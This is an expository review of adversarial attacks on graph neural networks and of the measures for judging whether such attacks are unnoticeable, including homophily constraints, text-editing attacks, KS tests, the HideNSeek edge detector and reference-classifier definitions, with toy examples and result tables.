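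The usual limits on such an attack are loose. The attacker may add a certain number of nodes, each with a certain number of links, and every feature must lie between the smallest and largest values in the original data. Chen and colleagues wanted a further limit based on homophily. An attacker usually doesn't know most of the labels, so they measured homophily from features. The node-centric homophily of node $u$ is

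$$h_u = \cos(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}$$

where $X_u$ is the node's row of features and $d_u$ its degree. The vector $r_u$ combines the neighbours' features, with less weight for neighbours that have many links. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.

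In the toy network, paper 1 has features (1, 1) and its only neighbour has (1, 0), so $h_1 = 0.71$. When the attacker links paper 1 to paper 6, which has (0, 1), its neighbours together contain both words and $h_1$ rises to 0.99. The link that flipped the prediction for paper 1 also made the paper more similar to its neighbours. The homophily of paper 6 falls from 1 to 0.89.

Chen and colleagues call an attack homophily unnoticeable if

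$$m(\mathcal{H}_G, \mathcal{H}_{G'}) \le \Delta_{\mathcal{H}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_G$ is the distribution of $h_u$ over all nodes of the original graph, $\mathcal{H}_{G'}$ is the same for the changed graph, $m$ measures the distance between distributions, and $\Delta_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest distance allowed. The definition doesn't specify $m$ or $\Delta_{\mathcal{H}}$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, covered in the next section, is one way to compare the distributions. Like the degree test, this constraint applies to the graph as a whole, so a few very odd nodes in a large network will hardly change the distance.

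### Why fake nodes disturb homophily

An attacker who links two existing papers has to work with the features those papers already have. When adding a fake node, the attacker can also choose its features, and the most damaging features are usually unlike those of nearby nodes.

Chen and colleagues show this by turning one kind of attack into the other. Suppose an ordinary attack adds an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$. The attacker can instead add a fake node $w$ that links to both, and set its features so that the effect on the prediction for $u$ is the same. The attacker then keeps adjusting the features of $w$ to do more harm. For a simplified GNN without nonlinear steps, they proved that the similarity between $w$ and $u$ never rises during this adjustment and ends up at or below the level of the ordinary attack.

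This makes fake nodes easy to counter. A defence can drop every edge between nodes that are too dissimilar, which is roughly what GNNGuard, a defence from 2020, does. Chen and colleagues found that such homophily-based defences removed nearly all the damage from existing injection attacks, while attacks that altered existing edges still had some effect. They also proved a version of this result, but under the strong assumption that a node's features reveal its class exactly.

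### The harmonious adversarial objective

Forbidding every dissimilar link would not give the attacker a usable constraint, because ordinary injection attacks would then lose all their links. Chen and colleagues instead added a reward for similarity to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(f(G')) - \lambda\, C(G, G'), \qquad C(G, G') = \frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u$$

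They call this the harmonious adversarial objective. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$, is the attack loss, typically the model's training loss with the sign reversed, so a lower value means more errors. $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of fake nodes, and $C$ is their average homophily. Since the attacker minimises the expression, subtracting $C$ favours fake nodes that resemble their neighbours. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this resemblance counts relative to causing errors, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary attack.

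To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a fake paper has one link, to a real paper with features (1, 0). The first feature pushes the classification towards neural networks and the second towards theory. We let features be negative, as standardised features can be, and fix the length of the fake paper's feature vector at 1. Its push towards theory is its second feature minus its first. A defence drops every link between papers whose similarity is zero or less.

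| $\lambda$ | Best features for the fake paper | Homophily | Push towards theory, no defence | Push towards theory, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (−0.45, 0.89) | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Any reward for similarity weakens the attack if the model has no defence. Against a defence, the attack works only when the fake paper is similar enough to keep its link but different enough to do harm.

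The experiments show the same pattern. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacker did not know the details of the trained models under attack and designed the fake nodes using a three-layer GCN instead. The table shows the accuracy of the best homophily-based defence against TDGIA, the leading injection attack at the time. Computers is a network of products bought together, and Arxiv is a large citation network. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that uses each node's own features and ignores links.

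| Network | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with the new objective | Model without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Arxiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

On all four networks, the attack with the new objective left the best of these defences less accurate than a model that ignores the graph. Chen and colleagues concluded that the defences had only seemed robust because earlier attacks used a shortcut that was easy to block. A noticeability constraint can therefore make a robustness test harder to pass, even though it gives the attacker fewer options.

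The objective made attacks weaker on undefended models, and its benefit averaged over all the models in the study was often small. On Cora, average accuracy under TDGIA was 66.9% without the objective and 65.2% with it.

The definition requires a distribution close to the original one, but $C$ doesn't include the original distribution. It only rewards higher homophily for the fake nodes. With a large enough $\lambda$, fake nodes could resemble their neighbours more closely than real nodes do, which is also a departure from the original. A fake node that copies its only neighbour has a homophily of 1, but a search for duplicates would find it. In practice, Chen and colleagues treated getting past homophily-based defences as an approximate check of the definition, so "unnoticeable" came to mean "not removed by these particular defences".

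They developed the objective for networks in which linked nodes are similar. A network without node features would first need a substitute for them, such as a vector summarising each node's position. They were surprised to find that the objective also helped attacks on networks where neighbours tend to differ. One possible reason they give is that the models still learn a subtler pattern there, such as nodes of the same class having similar mixtures of classes among their neighbours.

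### Words are harder to adjust than continuous features

The objective relies on gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change to a feature. Words, like edges, are discrete, so unlike continuous features they cannot change by a small amount. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* that the objective was less effective on discrete features, and suggested that this was probably because it relies on gradients from a stand-in model.

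They based this on plots of node similarity for one network of each kind, but their accuracy figures are consistent with it. They ran ATDGIA, a variant of TDGIA from Chen and colleagues' study, on two versions of Cora and Citeseer, adding fake nodes equal to 5% of the network. The table gives the average accuracy of three defended models.

| Network and features | ATDGIA | ATDGIA with the objective | Extra damage (percentage points) |
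|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, discrete | 98.3% | 90.8% | 7.5 |
| Cora, continuous | 98.5% | 81.9% | 16.6 |
| Citeseer, discrete | 98.9% | 95.1% | 3.8 |
| Citeseer, continuous | 98.6% | 88.1% | 10.5 |

These accuracies are higher than such models reach on clean data, so they were presumably measured only on nodes the model classified correctly before the attack. The objective added two to three times as much damage with continuous features. The continuous versions come from a benchmark that also reprocessed the networks, so they may differ in more than their features.

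Liu and colleagues also confirmed that the objective weakens attacks on undefended models. On the discrete version of Cora, adding it to TDGIA raised these models' accuracy from 89.9% to 92.9%.

Liu and colleagues' own attack, QUGIA, does not use gradients. It gives each fake node a copy of the target's features and links it to the target and some of the target's neighbours. It then changes a fixed number of features, querying the model to see which changes work best. With 5% fake nodes on the discrete version of Cora, the accuracy of both defended and undefended models fell to about 82%. On the continuous version of Citeseer, the similarity of a small number of nodes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, which Liu and colleagues thought homophily-based defences would be unlikely to detect.

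QUGIA keeps the fake node similar overall, but it changes each selected feature drastically. It adds or removes a word, or sets a continuous feature to the lowest or highest value in the data. Cosine similarity can stay high if only a few features change, but a node with several features at their extreme values might stand out to anyone who checks the features one by one.

### Borrowing features from real nodes

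One way to keep features plausible is to reuse those of real nodes. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, attacked models that classify news stories as fake or genuine from the way they spread. Graph transformers are models in which every node can draw on every other node, not just its neighbours. Each graph in the data is a tree of retweets, and each node is a user. The attacker could add users only from other trees, with their features unchanged, and the result had to remain a valid tree. Foth and colleagues describe this as impersonating an existing user who retweets the story. They chose this approach partly to avoid what they call a somewhat subjective definition of imperceptible features.

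The attacks halved the accuracy of some models by changing 2% of the edges. Yet when Foth and colleagues calculated node-centric homophily for the attacked trees, with budgets of 5% and 25%, they found no significant shift towards lower values. On stories about celebrities, the larger budget raised homophily for most models. The main exception was the transformer Polynormer, for which the highest values fell slightly. On political stories, the very highest values fell slightly and values just below them became more common.

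No attacked tree had homophily below the range in the training data, so a defence that removes nodes below that range would have removed nothing. Foth and colleagues suggest that the users in these trees were already very similar to one another. A user with more neighbours is compared with an average over more people, which is close to each of them when they are similar. They also infer that node-centric homophily does not capture the differences between users that the models rely on.

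These attacks were unnoticeable by Chen and colleagues' measure, even though they were not designed to be. The measure is useful against fake nodes with invented features, but much less useful where genuine nodes already look alike or the attacker can copy their features. It would also miss a real user who appears in a conversation they would never join.

### When the features come from text

In many graphs, a node's features represent a text, such as an abstract, a product description or a post. A language model usually converts the text into a vector, called an embedding, which the GNN takes as input. An attacker who changes the vector directly may create one that no readable text would produce.

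Suppose an embedding has two features that rise and fall together in every genuine text, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The usual limit only requires each feature to lie between 0 and 1, so it permits (1, 0), which no text produces. Real embeddings have hundreds of features and many such dependencies, so most combinations within the permitted range probably correspond to nothing a person would write. Features that list the words in a text have a similar problem. To match a chosen row of Cora's features, an attacker would have to write an abstract that contains every word marked in that row and none of the others that Cora records.

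Lei and Hu (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, criticised earlier injection attacks for generating only embeddings, not text, which makes them less practical and easier to detect. They designed three attacks that add actual text and found that requiring the text to be readable greatly affected how strong an attack could be. One of the three, based on word frequencies, balanced readability and damage well. Later attacks use large language models (LLMs) to write the text. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), an LLM writes the text of each fake node, following instructions about the node's topic and category.

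### Measuring whether altered text is plausible

Other attackers edit the text of existing nodes. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, IMDGA. It first masks different combinations of words to estimate how much each word contributes to the predictions for the node and its neighbours. A masked language model, trained to fill in missing words, then generates replacements for the words that contribute most. IMDGA scores each replacement by how uncertain it makes the predictions for the node and its neighbours. If new words are not enough to change the prediction, IMDGA also removes some edges.

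With the text encoder SBERT, IMDGA changed the prediction for 95% of its targets on Cora and 93% on Citeseer. In a separate test without edge removal, about 66% of attacks succeeded on Cora and 62% on Citeseer.

Fan and colleagues compared the altered texts with those from three attacks designed for ordinary text classification, using perplexity, similarity and human ratings. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case GPT-2, predicts a text. A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely next pieces of text. Similarity is the cosine between the BERT embeddings of the original and altered texts. Higher human ratings are better.

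| Attack | Perplexity, Cora | Similarity, Cora | Human rating, Cora | Perplexity, Citeseer | Similarity, Citeseer | Human rating, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 638 | 0.917 | 3.25 | 574 | 0.934 | 3.39 |
| TextHoaxer | 619 | 0.914 | 3.29 | 580 | 0.955 | 3.33 |
| SemAttack | 498 | 0.954 | 3.49 | 210 | 0.958 | 3.49 |
| IMDGA | 197 | 0.955 | 3.57 | 186 | 0.960 | 3.53 |

IMDGA did best on every measure. Its advantage was clearest in perplexity on Cora, while the human ratings were much closer together. On Citeseer, SemAttack was nearly as good throughout. The comparison has no row for the unaltered texts, so it doesn't show how close any attack came to genuine writing. A perplexity of 197 would be a large change if the original abstracts had a perplexity of 50, but a small one if they had 180.

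The similarity scores are also less informative than they look. Fan and colleagues derived a lower limit for them. If an attack replaces a share $\rho$ of the words, and each replacement has a similarity of at least $\gamma$ to the original word, then the similarity of the whole text is at least

$$1 - \rho^2(1 - \gamma)$$

They set the share of replaced words at 30%. Even with $\gamma = 0$, which allows replacements that have nothing in common with the original words, the formula gives at least 0.91. All the scores in the table lie between 0.91 and 0.96. The formula assumes that the embedding shifts in proportion to the share of words replaced, which may not be true of a real encoder. If the assumption is roughly right, an attack could replace 30% of the words in an abstract with unrelated ones and still score above 0.9.

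Fan and colleagues also checked the links and found that the distributions of degree and node-centric homophily were almost the same before and after the attack. They attribute this to the small number of edges IMDGA removes, so the similarity provides little evidence about the altered words.

In the attack *S-GAP* (October 2026), the attacker may revise the target's text within a similarity limit and add or remove at most two of its edges. An LLM reads the texts at both ends of each new edge and scores from 1 to 6 how plausible a relation between them is, with 5 and 6 counting as high. The original edges serve as a baseline, which IMDGA's comparison lacks. A baseline is needed because genuine papers also cite work on unexpected subjects, so even an untouched network would have some edges with low scores.

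### Does the text still mean the same?

Perplexity, embedding similarity and link plausibility do not show that a changed node keeps its true class. A text can be fluent but about a different subject, so low perplexity is not evidence that the text kept its meaning. Embedding similarity compares the original and changed texts, but it averages over the whole text, while the class may depend on one or two words. Replacing "neural" with "Bayesian" in an abstract would barely affect perplexity or embedding similarity, but could move the paper to another class. A link plausibility score has the same limitation, because a paper on probabilistic models can plausibly cite one on neural networks.

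The way IMDGA chooses words makes this a concern. It takes candidates from a masked language model, which fit the context but need not be synonyms of the word they replace. In "we train a ___ network", the words "neural", "Bayesian" and "social" all fit. The attack prioritizes the candidates that change the prediction most, and words associated with another class are likely to do that.

Some attacks deliberately change what a node's text is about. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), an LLM rewrites a paper's title to fit a different category while keeping some of the original words. The prompt asks for "a new paper". If the rewriting succeeds, a model that predicts the new category has classified the new title correctly.

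To check whether altered abstracts keep their topics, researchers could ask people to sort the abstracts into Cora's seven topics without showing the originals. If people chose the same topics for the altered abstracts as for the originals, that would be good evidence that the topics had not changed. Ratings of how natural a text sounds, or how similar it is to the original, do not show which class it belongs to.

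One kind of text attack comes close to the standard for images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tested attacks that change the stored characters of a text but not how it looks on screen, for instance by storing the characters in a different order from the one displayed. On LLaGA and GraphPrompter, two models that combine an LLM with a graph, reordering did far more damage than Metattack's changes to the edges. A person would still read the same words, so the correct class stays the same, but a program that compares the stored characters would find the change immediately.

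## Whether a defender could detect the changed edges

The degree test, the co-occurrence rule and the homophily constraint each keep one quantity close to its original value. An attacker can satisfy all three and still leave changed edges that a better-equipped defender would find. Jo and colleagues argue more generally that calling an attack unnoticeable is a prediction about what a defender will miss, so a test measures noticeability only if real defenders would use nothing stronger. In their view, the existing tests assume a naive defender who compares only a few summary statistics.

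They want a noticeability measure that forces attackers to do less damage to get a lower score, and that responds even when the attacker has changed only a few edges.

The weaker tests still matter for defenders who monitor only a few statistics, but passing them is no evidence that an attack would escape a defender who trains a model to detect unusual edges.

### Comparing whole distributions

Jo and colleagues examined four measures. One is the likelihood-ratio test on degrees from Nettack. The other three use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two lists of numbers without assuming a power law or any other shape. If $F_G(x)$ is the share of nodes in $G$ whose value is at most $x$, the KS statistic is the largest gap between the two graphs:

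$$D = \max_x\,|F_G(x) - F_{G'}(x)|$$

The three KS measures apply this to the nodes' degrees, clustering coefficients and node-centric homophily. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. In the toy network, paper 2 has three neighbours and only one of the three pairs, 3–4, is linked, so its coefficient is 1/3. If an attacker links paper 2 to paper 6, the coefficient falls to 1/6.

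The degree and clustering versions come from *Structack* (Hussain, Duricic and colleagues, 2021), which counts an attack as unnoticeable if neither test finds a significant difference at the 0.05 level. Jo and colleagues attribute the homophily version to Chen and colleagues, whose definition does not specify which distance to use.

For two lists of $n$ values, $D$ is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. For Cora, which has 2,708 papers, this threshold is 0.037, or 100 papers. An attacker who adds 50 links, about 1% of the total, each between two papers that had one link before, moves 100 papers from degree 1 to degree 2 and just fails the test. Results for Structack, an attack by Hussain and colleagues that links poorly connected nodes that are far apart, fit this estimate. On Cora, the versions that select nodes by degree passed at an attack rate of 0.75%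 but not at 1%.

However, $D$ depends on how many papers cross a given degree, not on how far they move. If an attacker links 99 papers to one another, this adds up to 4,851 links and nearly doubles the number of links in the network, but $D$ cannot exceed 99/2,708, which is below the cut-off. For the same reason, an attack on a single paper always passes the degree version of the test if it changes fewer than 99 of that paper's links. The KS test also wrongly treats two versions of one graph as independent samples, as the likelihood-ratio test does.

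### Choosing edges to suit the test

Jo and colleagues tested the four measures with adaptive attacks. They borrowed the idea from research on defences, where Mujkanovic and colleagues had called for adaptive attacks as the "gold standard" of evaluation. The procedure works for any attack and any measure:

1. Run the attack with a larger budget than it will really have, ignoring noticeability, to get a pool of candidate edges.
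2. Add edges from the pool one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the noticeability score lowest.
3. Stop when the real budget runs out.

PGD generated the candidates. This attack treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by following the gradient of the model's loss, and then converts each one into a decision to change the edge or leave it. The pool of candidates was four times the attacker's budget, so at an attack rate of 4% on a version of Cora with 5,278 edges, the attacker picks 211 edges out of 844.

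The adaptive attacks scored 64% to 100% lower on noticeability than the original ones, and at least 97% lower on three of the four measures. Attack performance fell by at most 2 percentage points, and it rose for the clustering and likelihood-ratio measures. This is probably because PGD finds many edges that do about the same harm, so an attacker can choose the less noticeable ones with almost no loss in performance.

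In another experiment on Cora, Jo and colleagues used a pool equal to 20% of the edges and tracked the scores as the adaptive attack grew. The scores stayed near zero up to attack rates of 5% to 12%, depending on the measure, and none of the four reached significance until the attack rate exceeded 10%. The attacker also has fewer candidates to choose from as the pool empties, so a larger pool might have delayed detection further.

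For the likelihood-ratio test, Jo and colleagues set the threshold at the conventional p-value of 0.05, but Nettack's limit for $\Lambda$ is almost a thousand times lower than the value that corresponds to that threshold. A score that looks like zero on their scale may still exceed Nettack's limit, so the experiment does not show that Nettack's own rule would permit an attack rate of 10%.

The tests are also better at detecting attackers who do not adapt. Hussain and colleagues reported the highest attack rate at which each attack passed both of their tests. On Cora, this was 1% for Metattack, 2.5% for random links, 5% for DICE (which adds links between classes and removes links within them) and 7.5% for PGD. Jo and colleagues used PGD, so their attack was already hard to detect with these tests.

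They call the two faults "bypassable" and "overlooking". A measure is bypassable if attackers can greatly lower their score while doing almost as much damage. It is overlooking if an adaptive attack scores near zero despite changing a considerable share of the edges. For example, if adapting an attack at a rate of 2% cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.3 with little loss of damage, the measure is bypassable but not overlooking, because a score of 0.3 may still arouse suspicion.

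The measures follow simple, fixed rules, so attackers can bypass them. The measures also miss small attacks because they average over the whole graph.

### Learning to recognise suspicious edges

As an alternative, Jo and colleagues proposed HideNSeek, which scores every edge separately. Its edge scorer, LEO, takes the possibly attacked graph and estimates how likely each edge is to be original. It combines three modules:

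- A GNN, such as a GCN, summarises each node from its features and its neighbours in the attacked graph, and a further layer turns the two summaries into a score for the edge.
- Another GNN does the same on a different graph, which LEO builds by linking nodes with similar summaries. This makes it less dependent on links that an attacker may have planted.
- The last module simply measures how similar the two nodes are, for example by the cosine of their features.

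The final score is a weighted average,

$$f(u,v) = a_G s_G + a_S s_S + a_P s_P$$

where $s_G$, $s_S$ and $s_P$ are the scores from the three modules. The weights $a_G$, $a_S$ and $a_P$ add up to 1, and LEO learns to set them separately for each pair of nodes. If the modules give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the edge scores 0.32.

A defender who relies only on feature similarity can remove a genuine link before the attacker's. In the toy network, papers 4 and 5 are genuinely linked but have no words in common, so their cosine similarity is 0. The attacker's link joins papers 1 and 6, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71 because both contain "proof".

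LEO trains without labels showing which edges the attacker added. It uses every edge in the attacked graph as a positive example and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs of nodes as negative examples. The positive examples therefore include the attack edges, which could lead LEO to score such edges as normal. To limit this, LEO drops the positive examples with the lowest current scores in each round of training.

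The negative examples need no such filter. If an attacker deletes 264 links from Cora, a random sample of 5,278 from the about 3.7 million unlinked pairs would include fewer than one deleted link on average.

The filter cannot distinguish an attack edge from a genuine but unusual one. For example, a paper that applies neural networks to a distant field may have several real citations that look out of place. If LEO drops them from training, it becomes more likely to score similar citations as attacks.

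### Turning edge scores into one number

The HideNSeek score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a standard measure of how well a ranking separates two groups. Suppose LEO scores a graph's three original edges 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two edges an attacker added 0.6 and 0.2. We go through the edges from the highest score to the lowest and, at each one, record the share of each group we have passed.

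| Edge | Score | Share of original edges passed | Share of added edges passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Original | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Added | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Original | 0.4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Added | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the share of original edges that score above each threshold against the share of added edges that do. Its height is 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half, so the area under it (AUROC) is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen original edge scores higher than a randomly chosen added one. Only one of the six possible pairs is in the wrong order, with the original edge at 0.4 and the added edge at 0.6. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, so a higher AUROC means a more noticeable attack.

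AUROC is calculated from the share of added edges and the share of original edges that a detector flags, so it does not shrink just because the attacker adds fewer edges. HideNSeek uses AUROC to avoid overlooking small attacks.

The appendix to Jo and colleagues' paper gives the wrong formula for the two shares. It divides both by the number of edges passed so far, and both groups include the original edges that survive the attack. For an attack that only adds edges, the horizontal value would then always be 1 and the area 0. Their results can't have come from that formula, and the paper describes the ordinary calculation elsewhere. More importantly, the score is undefined for an attack that only deletes edges, because there are no added edges to rank.

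### How well the scorer finds attack edges

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges, under five attacks on six networks at an attack rate of 10%. Two of the rivals measure how close the nodes are, six are based on GCNs, and three are simple regression models that use degree, clustering or homophily. Two of the 30 combinations could not run. LEO had the highest AUROC in 23 of the remaining 28, including one tie. These are the five it lost:

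| Attack and network | LEO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, LastFMAsia | 0.853 | 0.896 (homophily model) |
| PGD, Chameleon | 0.880 | 0.943 (degree model) |
| PGD, Squirrel | 0.926 | 0.955 (clustering model) |
| DICE, Squirrel | 0.938 | 0.947 (MetaGC) |
| Metattack, Squirrel | 0.970 | 0.972 (SVD) |

Four of the five are on Chameleon and Squirrel, networks of Wikipedia pages in which fewer than a quarter of links join pages of the same class. The gaps under DICE and Metattack are small. Those under PGD are larger, and in all three cases the best performer was a simple model built on one of the statistics the older tests use. Degree, clustering and homophily therefore contain useful evidence about individual edges, but the older tests lose much of it by comparing only whole-graph distributions.

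In networks with strong homophily, cosine similarity alone detected the changed edges fairly well. On Citeseer, it scored between 0.88 and 0.90 under all five attacks, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for LEO. On Squirrel, it did no better than chance.

To test whether attackers could bypass HideNSeek, Jo and colleagues generated a fixed set of PGD edges and added them either in random order or in the order that kept the score lowest. HideNSeek was consistently harder to bypass than the four older measures. It also gave a considerable score at an attack rate of 2%, where the others mostly detected nothing significant.

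This adaptation is fairly mild. The attacker picks from edges that PGD chose without regard to LEO, and by the end has added the same edges in both cases. Jo and colleagues say that generating new edges for every budget would have taken too long. An attacker who designed edges to evade LEO from the start could probably lower the score further.

### Scoring altered features

HideNSeek also has a version for attacks on node features. Its scorer, LFO, is an autoencoder, a network that learns which combinations of features are normal by learning to reproduce its input. Its training is much like LEO's, with the words in each paper as positive examples and random words that don't appear in it as negative ones.

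On Cora, Jo and colleagues compared it with a score based on Nettack's co-occurrence rule. The table gives the AUROC for two attacks that alter features. A higher AUROC means better detection.

| Attack and attack rate | Co-occurrence | LFO |
|---|---|---|
| RWCS, 4% | 0.522 | 0.769 |
| RWCS, 16% | 0.626 | 0.940 |
| Metattack, 4% | 0.715 | 0.944 |
| Metattack, 16% | 0.765 | 0.943 |

The co-occurrence score did only slightly better than chance at detecting the smaller RWCS attack. But the rule as printed contains errors. Its threshold leaves out the division by the number of words in the paper, so no word could pass in a paper with two or more words. The score is also supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but its formula gives values far above 1. If the experiment used these formulas as printed, the comparison may be unfair to the older rule.

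### From a ranking to an alarm

LEO scores edges using only the graph, but computing the AUROC requires knowing which edges are original, which a defender normally would not. HideNSeek is therefore a tool for researchers to estimate how well a defender using LEO would do. The defender would see only a list of scores, and some edges rank last even in a graph that nobody has attacked.

To act on the scores, the defender has to choose a threshold, and even a good AUROC can mean many false alarms. Suppose an attacker adds one link to Cora and HideNSeek gives an AUROC of 0.9, which suggests a noticeable attack. At that score, 10% of the original links, about 528, still look more suspicious than the attacker's.

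For larger attacks, we can estimate the false alarms from LEO's AUROC, which was 0.894 against Metattack on Cora. If the scores of original and added edges follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the original edges would also flag about 55% of the added ones. In the table, we assume that the AUROC stays the same for smaller attacks.

| Edges added to Cora | Added edges flagged | Original edges flagged | Share of flagged edges that are attacks |
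|---|---|---|---|
| 528 (10%) | 289 | 264 | 52% |
| 106 (2%) | 58 | 264 | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 264 | 1% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the added edges. If the defender sets it so that only 1% of original edges are flagged, LEO catches just 29% of the added edges. At an attack rate of 2%, 37% of the flagged edges are then attacks. For an attack on one node, nearly every alarm is false at either threshold.

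How much wrongly flagged edges matter depends on what the defender does next. If they only delete the flagged edges before training a model, losing a few hundred genuine ones may do little harm. Jo and colleagues found that deleting LEO's lowest-scored edges made GNNs more accurate on attacked graphs, by up to 12.4% compared with the best rival filter. Wrongly flagged edges are a bigger problem for a bank that has to investigate every flagged payment.

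Other researchers have used measures that reveal this problem. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, judged their models by the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. They chose it because many correctly ignored cases can inflate the AUROC. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) introduced a detector that needs no labels and reported the share of attacks it catches at a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught at least 88% across two networks and four types of attack. Another detector caught 84% on one network and 17% on the other, so a threshold that works on one network may fail on another.

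### Newer detectors, older tests

Jo and colleagues' argument also applies to HideNSeek, which measures noticeability only as long as defenders have nothing better than LEO. Several newer methods also try to find or weaken attack edges.

Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, trained a model to restore damaged graphs. They took a clean graph, added 1.5 times as many random edges as it originally had, removed some edges of both kinds, and trained the model to distinguish original edges from added ones. At test time, the model adjusts the weight of every edge in up to five rounds before a separate GNN makes the predictions. Unlike LEO, it has known examples of added edges to learn from, but it needs a clean graph for training.

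This adaptive test was also more demanding than the one Jo and colleagues used, because the attacker knew the whole model and could design edges against it. With the largest budget on Cora, the attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 79.4% to 29.3%. With the new model in front of the GCN, accuracy fell to 61.3%, so the attacker still found damaging edges that got past the defence.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, trained their detector, ProGAP, on edges that PGD had added to one network and then adapted it to others. Like LEO, it combines graph structure with feature similarity. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora, accuracy with ProGAP was 77.4%, falling to 62.8% without the structural part and 65.7% without the similarity part. Against attackers who knew the defence, ProGAP kept 71.5% accuracy on Cora, compared with 59.0% for an undefended GCN.

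Both studies evaluate their methods by the accuracy of the final predictions. This shows that each defence works, but not how many attack edges it finds or how many genuine edges it discards, so it is hard to say whether either method would give a stricter measure of noticeability than LEO.

When nodes have texts, a defender can also use them to find changed edges. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) uses a language model to score each edge by how relevant its two nodes' texts are to each other, and removes edges with low scores. It uses a smaller model to search for genuine edges that the attacker may have deleted, because scoring every possible pair of nodes with the language model would take too long. HideNSeek cannot measure deletions on their own.

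Attack research has been slower to change. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still describes Nettack's changes as "virtually undetectable" because they are small, and cites the degree test as evidence that Metattack is hard to detect. Liu and colleagues relied on the distribution of homophily.

Heijmans and colleagues cite Jo and colleagues' paper, but their own measure is another fixed statistic. They attacked models used to find suspicious patterns in payment networks, and penalised any change in the number of two- and three-step cycles, in which money returns to the account it came from. When the attacker rewired 10% of the payments, a small penalty greatly reduced the change in these counts and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. They present this as a sign that the attack is plausible and effective. By Jo and colleagues' standard, it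 shows that the measure can be bypassed. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor tracking other statistics might detect the attack.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether an attack preserves the label. If an attacker links a theory paper to a neural-network paper that has 50 neighbours on its own topic, a good scorer may easily find the link, but the link does not change the neural-network paper's class. The link between papers 1 and 6 in the toy network looks natural because they share a word, but it could change the correct class of paper 1 if that paper's words leaned towards theory.

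## Whether the change alters a node's true class

If the link between papers 1 and 6 changes the model's prediction, the new prediction may be a mistake, or the link may justify it. Deciding which requires a standard for the correct class that does not come from the model under test. Gosch and colleagues supplied one in 2023 by adding a second classifier to the definition of an adversarial example.

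### The reference classifier

Let $f$ be the model under test and $g$ a reference classifier, whose answer counts as the true class. Suppose an attacker with a limited budget turns the graph $G$ into $G'$. The changed graph is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$. The model gives the right class before the attack. If it is already wrong, that is an ordinary error, which accuracy measures anyway.
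2. $g(G')_v = g(G)_v$. The reference classifier gives the same class before and after, so the change preserves the label.
3. $f(G')_v \neq g(G)_v$. The model no longer gives that class.

An ordinary robustness test compares a model's predictions before and after the change with the same recorded label, so it assumes that condition 2 holds. If condition 2 fails, a model whose prediction stays the same has failed to account for the change.

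The idea comes from work on images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) responded to claims that a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust, using human vision as their example of a reference classifier. If two nearby images belong to different classes, an accurate classifier must give them different labels, and the older definition counts that as a weakness. Suggala and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if the definition excludes changes to the true class and the reference classifier is the best possible one. Gosch and colleagues proved a similar result for a node newly added to a graph.

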